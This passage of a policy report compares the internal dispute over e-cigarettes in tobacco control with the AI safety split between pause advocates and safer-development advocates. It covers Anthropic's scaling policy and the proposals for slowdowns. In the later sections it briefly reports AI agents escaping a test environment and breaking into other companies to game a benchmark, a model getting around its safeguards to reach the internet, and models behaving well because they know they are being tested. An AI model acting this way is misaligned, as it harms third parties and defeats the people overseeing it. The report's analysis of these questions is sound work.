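When Smith and colleagues returned to 11 of the organizations in 2019 and 2020, the debate had calmed down, mainly because the law had been settled. A few health organizations had also become less worried about vapes.

### Attempts at dialogue

British officials tried to build a consensus by bringing health organizations together before they took public positions. One told Hawkins and Ettelt that officials had to "bring the family around the kitchen table", and admitted that some of the people outside the consensus had not been invited. The effort helped to produce a joint defence of Public Health England in 2015, but it did not include the critics it needed to persuade.

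The Morven Dialogues in the United States had a similar problem. The University of Virginia ran them with Scott Ballin, a former vice-president of the American Heart Association. The dialogues brought tobacco and vape companies together with researchers and health advocates, and had met six times by 2018. *Civil Dialogue on Tobacco, Nicotine, and Alternative Products Harm Reduction* (Institute for Engagement & Negotiation, 2019) contains the ten core principles they produced. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours harm reduction, reported in *Need for dialogue on tobacco harm reduction* that the meetings attracted industry and the "handful" of public health people already known to support the idea.

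R Street blames a belief within public health that talking to the industry means collaborating with the enemy. But that belief is part of the dispute. Campaigners who think companies should have no part in health policy could hardly discuss policy with them without first giving up that position. A meeting without companies would have been easier for them to attend. Truth Initiative held one in 2016, a two-day conference called "Rethinking Nicotine", and invited supporters of harm reduction, but that was before Juul spread through American high schools.

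Others objected to the labels "opponents" and "supporters" of e-cigarettes, which Balfour and his fourteen co-authors had used. In January 2022 thirteen researchers, including Cohen and Krishnan-Sarin, replied in the same journal with *Balancing Risks and Benefits of E-Cigarettes in the Real World*. They called the division a false dichotomy, and Filter quotes them as writing that it "highlights division rather than the many areas in which there is agreement". They thought most scientists would agree that vapes have a place for adults who want to switch and that young people should not experiment with nicotine. Accepting a place for vapes was a concession for two of the thirteen, Thomas Eissenberg and Pamela Ling, who had signed the June 2014 letter. The thirteen also accused Balfour and his co-authors of presenting vapes as the only solution, although Balfour's paper had proposed higher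 cigarette taxes too.

Another letter in the same journal shows how hard it was to give up the labels. In *Unbalanced Authorship Cannot Produce Balanced Consideration of E-Cigarettes*, Maziak (2022) objected that all fifteen past presidents were proponents of vaping. This is true, and readers should know it, but it doesn't show which of their arguments was wrong.

After leaving the FDA, Mitch Zeller gave a talk at the University of Michigan in which he asked for "a commitment to seek common ground" and complained that the two sides were talking past each other. He also said that the "loudest mouths in the field" had no interest in agreement. Filter's article *Can the US Tobacco Control Debate Ever Find Common Ground?* describes the talk. R Street paid for the article, and Filter's publisher has taken grants from Philip Morris International.

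According to the same article, Kenneth Warner and Cliff Douglas wanted to win both camps over to their plan for adult-only vape shops and higher cigarette taxes. Warner said their paper had drawn "much less reaction" than they had hoped. Four campaign groups on the precautionary side did not answer *Filter*'s questions, and Michael Bloomberg declined to meet Warner, Douglas and a colleague. Some of the vape trade disliked the plan too, and the head of one manufacturers' association said limiting sales to adult-only shops went too far.

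*Filter* suggests that the campaign groups saw no need to negotiate because they were winning. This is plausible, since Californians had just voted to ban most flavoured nicotine products, but the groups may also have distrusted the magazine. Douglas planned a new organization at Michigan to host calmer discussions. About a year later he took charge of the foundation that Philip Morris International had funded, which must have made the precautionary camp less willing to accept him as a host.

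### A research society in trouble

The most sustained attempt to repair relations took place inside the Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco (SRNT), whose past presidents had written the 2021 article. SRNT (2025) says that once-respectful disagreements had sometimes become "quite acrimonious". Its board spent more than a year consulting members, holding discussions with an outside facilitator and drafting a statement of shared values.

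Many of the arguments were about industry. The Society barred tobacco company employees from membership in 2010, from reviewing papers by 2017 and from its conference in 2021. In 2024 it stopped accepting research funded by tobacco companies, on the recommendation of its Racial Equity Task Force, which cited the industry's history of racism. The ban covers money from any foundation that a tobacco company has ever funded, but not from vape companies with no tobacco company as an owner.

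The 2024 ban changed little in practice because industry-funded work had already shrunk to two or three of the more than 120 papers in the Society's journal each year, and to fewer than 10 of over 1,200 conference submissions. The ban still prompted two opposing commentaries, one arguing that such research had no place in the Society and the other that openness and disclosure were the better safeguard. The two groups of writers each began their meetings with the board by saying how much they had in common with the other group.

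Members almost unanimously supported the new values, including scientific integrity, diversity of opinion and respect for all people. They also shared the goals of advancing science, improving health and saving lives. This was encouraging but not very informative, because people on either side of the vaping dispute could accept all of these. The board acknowledged that the values might conflict, and it left the disagreement over vape companies and industry consultants to its successors.

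### Deadlock at the treaty conference

Governments also failed to agree at COP11, held in Geneva in November 2025, shortly after WHO published its position paper against harm reduction as the industry uses the term. Sassmannshausen (2025), in *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*, reports that delegates had two rival drafts on new nicotine products. Brazil's draft encouraged governments to take further measures to prevent nicotine addiction, while the draft from Saint Kitts and Nevis was more sympathetic to harm reduction. After many hours of debate without consensus, the conference postponed the question to COP12, in Yerevan in 2027.

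The Global Alliance for Tobacco Control gave Saint Kitts and Nevis its "Dirty Ashtray Award", a mock prize for obstructing progress. Gan Quan called the level of industry interference unprecedented and the composition of some delegations "a bit out of control". The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an industry-aligned group, held a rival conference in the same city and accused WHO of being ideological.

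Industry influence on delegations is a serious possibility, given the companies' record, and governments should disclose who pays their delegates. But Sassmannshausen reports no evidence that a company wrote the Saint Kitts draft. The FCTC's definition of tobacco control includes harm reduction, so a government could propose it without outside help. Treating the proposal itself as proof of interference leaves governments no legitimate way to raise harm reduction.

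The same delegates did agree to ask governments to consider holding companies liable for the harm they cause and to take stronger action on tobacco waste. The *COP11 Synopsis* (2025) from ASH, an American campaign group separate from the British charity, adds that the delegates invited governments to consider an expert report on "forward-looking measures", which include generational bans on tobacco sales like Britain's. The conference even called for an end to the sale and use of vapes on United Nations premises.

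### What the split cost

The harm to young researchers is the best documented. Trainees in SRNT asked to speak to the facilitator without board members or staff present, because they feared that saying the wrong thing would hurt their careers. Hostile emails on the Society's mailing list intimidated them, and they worried that being on the "wrong side" would lose them grants. The board warned that some might be thinking of leaving the field. If they left, the field would lose researchers who had not yet taken a side.

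The dispute also left ministers without clear advice, since, as Hawkins observes in a separate chapter on the British debate, e-cigarettes divided the experts they had previously relied on. This division had some benefit, because a united recommendation would have hidden real uncertainty. A health charity worker had a different worry, telling Hawkins and Ettelt that the excitement over vapes was distracting people from the continuing harm of tobacco.

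It is harder to show that the split slowed progress against smoking. Smoking kept falling in Britain and the United States, though it might have fallen faster with a united movement. In Britain, the allies largely kept working together on issues involving cigarettes or children. ASH and the British Medical Association had disagreed about vaping in enclosed public places, but both supported the generational ban.

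Support for the ban is better evidence of unity than agreement on age limits, because the tobacco and vape companies in the Scottish study supported age limits too. The ban threatens the companies' future cigarette sales, and people in both camps were willing to fight for it.

### Philip Morris's plan to divide the movement

Some campaigners believe the industry engineered the split. Weishaar and colleagues cite internal Philip Morris documents on the company's Project Sunrise, which ran from 1994 to 2006 and aimed to weaken tobacco control by exploiting differences of opinion within it.

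The documents are good evidence of what the company wanted, but they don't show that it caused the dispute over vapes. Hon Lik invented the modern e-cigarette outside the large tobacco companies, which bought into the business later. Researchers were already arguing about snus and other substitutes before vapes were common. Tobacco companies' presence also doesn't always lead to a dispute. Ettelt and Hawkins (2018), in *Scientific Controversy, Issue Salience, and E‐Cigarette Regulation*, compared England, where the rules on vapes were controversial, with Germany, where they were not, although the same companies sell cigarettes in both.

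Tobacco companies probably took advantage of a disagreement that already existed. British American Tobacco echoed the May letter on the day it became public, and Philip Morris International later paid for a foundation that many in tobacco control would not work with. Both could gain from a divided opposition, whatever the people they quoted or funded believed.

The tobacco industry's wish to divide the movement is no more a reason to restrict vapes than to promote them, because either camp could restore unity by giving in to the other. This would be true even if Philip Morris's plan had worked exactly as the company hoped.

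## The comparison with AI safety: pause or safer development

People who warn about the dangers of advanced AI also began with a common position. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies were building the most capable systems. The statement did not specify what anyone should do about the risk.

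The signatories' allies have since divided over that question. Pause advocates want governments to halt development of the most capable systems until developers can show that it is safe to continue. Safer-development advocates want development to continue with better safeguards, and many work with or inside AI companies. Both groups worry most about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task and that people might be unable to control.

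Other writers have compared AI companies with tobacco companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla argued that large technology companies fund academics much as cigarette makers did, and can influence what those academics study. The comparison below is this report's own and concerns a different subject, the two movements' internal disputes.

### The case for a pause

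Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the starkest case for stopping AI development in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers adjust billions of numbers in an AI system until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. A superintelligent system might pursue a goal incompatible with human survival, and would have good reason to hide this until nobody could stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humanity could not recover from the first serious failure, and they want an international treaty to stop development and control the specialized chips it needs.

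PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, also wants a treaty that would stop training of the most powerful systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. The broader superintelligence statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is wide scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support.

The physicist Max Tegmark runs the Future of Life Institute, which organized that statement. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark (2025) says he invited the head of every leading American AI company to sign, and none did. He wants binding standards for AI like the FDA's for medicines, which companies may not sell until independent experts have judged them safe.

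An OpenAI employee who replied to Tegmark objected that superintelligence has no agreed definition, and feared that a ban would drive companies and countries to develop it in secret. Another critic complained that Yudkowsky had no realistic plan for getting hostile governments to accept a treaty broader than any existing one. Tegmark answers that the wording of laws can wait until there is political will for a ban. Many laws begin this way, but it means that people asked to sign cannot tell what the ban would stop.

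### The case for safer development

Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a company that sells AI, has written the fullest defence of safer development over a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

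Amodei also thinks a careful company can improve its competitors' safety practices, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

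Anthropic tried to commit itself to caution in advance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stronger safeguards ready. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

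In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, repeats the argument.

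Version 3.0 kept two narrower promises to delay. Anthropic will delay if it cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and either it has a clear lead or all its close competitors can make such an argument. Neither promise applies when several careless companies are about equally advanced, which is the situation pause advocates fear most.

In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had partly worked. It had pushed the company to build filters against dangerous requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months. But the capability thresholds had not produced agreement about the risks, because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one. The post added that governments had been slow to act.

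### Where the disputes are alike

"Others will build it anyway" plays the same part in the AI dispute as "smokers will smoke anyway" does in the vaping dispute. Each implies that refusing to deal with a dangerous product leaves people with a worse one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, though all of them might prefer that everyone slow down.

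There is much better evidence that most smokers would keep smoking without vapes than that AI companies would keep racing if one of them stopped. In the English quitting trial, 90% of those who received nicotine replacement were smoking a year later, which shows roughly what happens without vapes. No such comparison group is possible for AI companies. The prediction about AI companies can also be partly self-fulfilling, since each company that races because it expects others to race gives them another reason to do so.

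Money raises the same suspicions in both movements. Tegmark says that an employee of a leading AI company would have signed the 2025 statement but feared the effect on their career. The OpenAI employee replied that colleagues could sign without harm, and someone else suggested that they might also be worried about future managers. Tegmark warns against assuming that company funding predicts which camp a person belongs to.

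The conflict of interest is more direct in AI, though. Doctors and academics outside the industry wrote the harm-reduction camp's main texts, such as the Royal College of Physicians' reports, and researchers who declared no industry funding wrote most of the supportive articles. In AI, companies and their chief executives wrote several of the best-known arguments for safer development. Those arguments may still be right, but readers have more reason to want them checked.

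Broken promises have also damaged trust. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and had asked to be held to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered any company's safety commitments worthless.

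The resemblance to light cigarettes is limited, because cigarette companies hid what they knew for decades, while Anthropic announced its change and published its reasons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, also points out that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. Even so, a promise to pause does little good if the company can withdraw it when competition makes it hard to keep, since that is when it would be needed. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

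In both fields, products change faster than researchers can study them. E-cigarette trials test devices that are often no longer sold by the time the results appear. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of whether its models help people do dangerous biology, and found that more powerful models become available before such studies finish.

People in between are under pressure to choose, as in the Scottish debate over vaping. Tegmark divided AI safety advocates into those who want to "race to superintelligence safely" and those who don't want to race. One person who replied to the LessWrong copy of *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* fitted neither group. This person wanted to try for global coordination and invest in safety in case coordination fails, but did not want a fairly responsible developer to stop alone. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, another response, called Tegmark's division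 counterproductive.

Others welcomed *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*. One person reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum and announced that they no longer identified with effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, because they thought most of its money and influence was on the wrong side.

The labels used in the AI debate are partisan too. Few advocates of safer development would say they want to race, just as few in the precautionary camp in tobacco control call themselves "abstinence-only". In the other direction, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) warns against "doomerism" and describes some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 as quasi-religious.

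### Where the comparison fails

Smokers were dying before e-cigarettes existed and would have kept dying without them, but superintelligence endangers nobody until someone builds it. The developers who offer to make it safer are therefore also creating the danger, and their closest counterparts in the tobacco dispute are the cigarette makers. People with diseases that AI might cure are the equivalent of the smokers who die while regulators wait. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI might cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a pause would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. However, his forecast is much less certain than the death toll from smoking, and current systems can do some of this medical work during a pause on stronger ones.

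The second difference probably matters most. A smoker who switches completely replaces cigarettes with vapes, but a safer AI model does not take a riskier one out of use. As a hypothetical example, suppose that four companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a fifth, more careful company joins them with an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from about 18.5% to 19.4%.

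| Situation | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Four companies at 5% | 18.5% |
| The careful company joins, and the others don't change | 19.4% |
| It joins, and its example lowers the others to 4% | 15.9% |
| It joins, and competition raises the others to 6% | 22.7% |

The careful company adds to the total risk unless it changes what the others do. Their risk only has to fall from 5% to about 4.8% to offset the risk the company adds, but an equally small rise would increase the total further. The argument for working inside the industry therefore depends less on how safe a company's own models are than on whether it makes its competitors more careful or just faster.

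There is some evidence for each effect, but nobody has measured the two against each other. Other companies did copy Anthropic's policy, and Amodei admits that leading the field accelerates it. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its competitors into both races, and that this is a bad tradeoff if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

The two cases also differ on consent. Smoking harms mainly the smoker, so supporters of vapes can appeal to an adult's right to choose between two risks. Nobody can avoid the risk from superintelligence by declining to use it, which is why the 2025 statement asks for public support as well as proof of safety. One of Tegmark's critics replied that the public had once opposed smallpox vaccine, seatbelts and unleaded petrol, all of which turned out well. That is a fair warning against deciding everything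 by poll, but a government could have repealed a mistaken seatbelt law, while it might not be able to undo a decision to build superintelligence.

For the same reason, countries cannot learn from one another as safely as they have with vapes. Australia could restrict vapes while New Zealand allowed their open sale, and each could study the other's results. If one country's AI escapes control, countries that banned such AI may suffer as well.

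Researchers studying ways to quit smoking get trial results within months and can run another trial if the results are disappointing, but nobody could try again after an AI catastrophe that killed everyone. People can still learn beforehand by studying how weaker systems fail. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Amodei treats this as a warning that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

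Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weaker AI systems will hold for a superintelligent one, though some of their critics find this doubt implausible. The light cigarette is a reason to take it seriously. It scored well on the testing machine but delivered far more tar to smokers than the machine measured, partly because some smokers unknowingly covered the holes in the filter. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, so a system might behave well in a test because it knew it was being tested.

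Finally, a pause is meant to end, while someone who gives up nicotine usually hopes never to use it again. PauseAI would lift its pause once developers could show that their systems were safe. Some other campaigners would never allow superintelligence, but people replying to Tegmark thought the two groups would recommend the same things for now. In practice, whether a pause differs from a permanent ban depends on the conditions for lifting it. Neither Congress nor the FDA ever said how many smokers a flavoured vape had to help for each young person it attracted, and most applicants failed. A pause that lasts until there is "broad" scientific agreement could also last forever if nobody defines how broad the agreement must be.

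### A year of slowing down

During 2026 some of the most prominent safer-development advocates began to ask for a slowdown. The turning point came that summer, when employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed the break-ins. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Fortune (2026) names Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories, who eventually numbered 1,386.

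The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the idea in similar terms, saying that development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Still, the signatories worked for the companies whose competition supposedly made a slowdown impossible, and they were asking for a way out of that competition. Smokers who want to quit are in a similar position, except that they can't free one another from addiction by agreement, as companies can from competition.

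Amodei went further in September, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now might greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Altman agreed that development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

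The companies also paused or delayed some of their own work. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. It did so after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new leading model for research on more capable successors.

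Amodei wants a law requiring such a wait to last 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic's own. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that regulators could block the training of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He did not propose values for the thresholds, and he described Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

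Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to NDTV Profit.

A rule that blocks training until safety catches up is a conditional pause, regardless of what Amodei calls it. The camps now differ mainly over whether the condition for stopping has already been met, who should decide, and who has to prove what. Pause advocates want development to stop until someone proves it safe, while Amodei's plan would let it continue until a model crossed a threshold.

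There are good reasons to doubt the companies' conversion. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay, and that the company had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before announcing it. A delay is more credible because it is a sacrifice for a newly listed company, but the company also benefits from a reputation for safety and from a law that slows its competitors too. Mowshowitz writes that outside evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that companies promised. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. If Amodei would, he disagrees with pause advocates mainly about whether other countries would comply, rather than about whether AI can be built safely at all, which would be the main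 disagreement if he refused.

### Practical lessons

Vaping and AI differ too much for the record of vaping to show which side is right about AI, but some lessons about how to conduct the argument apply despite those differences.

Each side of the AI debate should say in advance what would change its mind. Neither camp in the e-cigarette dispute did this for vaping in England, and they still disagree about what the English figures show. Pause advocates could name the tests a developer would have to pass before resuming work, and Amodei could name the findings that would make Anthropic stop. This is more urgent for AI than it was for vaping, because there may be little time to argue about what a result means once it arrives.

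Outsiders should be able to check any promise a company makes, and the company should not be able to cancel it alone. With light cigarettes, health authorities relied on a test that the industry designed. Evaluators with real access to AI companies would be an improvement, provided the companies cannot choose, pay or dismiss them. Cliff Douglas set a similar condition when he made Philip Morris International hand over its money and end its involvement.

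The camps can also work on measures they both need, as ASH and the British Medical Association did with the generational tobacco ban. In AI, the best candidate is probably a reliable way to verify who is training which models, and on how many chips. Without it, a pause treaty would be unenforceable, and companies that want to slow down could not trust their competitors to do the same. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* have already asked for such tools, and a pause advocate could support that request without accepting anything else the companies say.

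Leaders on both sides should make it safe for people to disagree with them. At least one AI company employee was afraid to sign a public statement, much as the young nicotine researchers feared for their careers. Much of the expertise needed to judge AI systems is inside the companies that build them, so the field shouldn't treat everyone who works there as compromised. The companies, for their part, can't credibly claim to welcome criticism if their staff are afraid to offer it.
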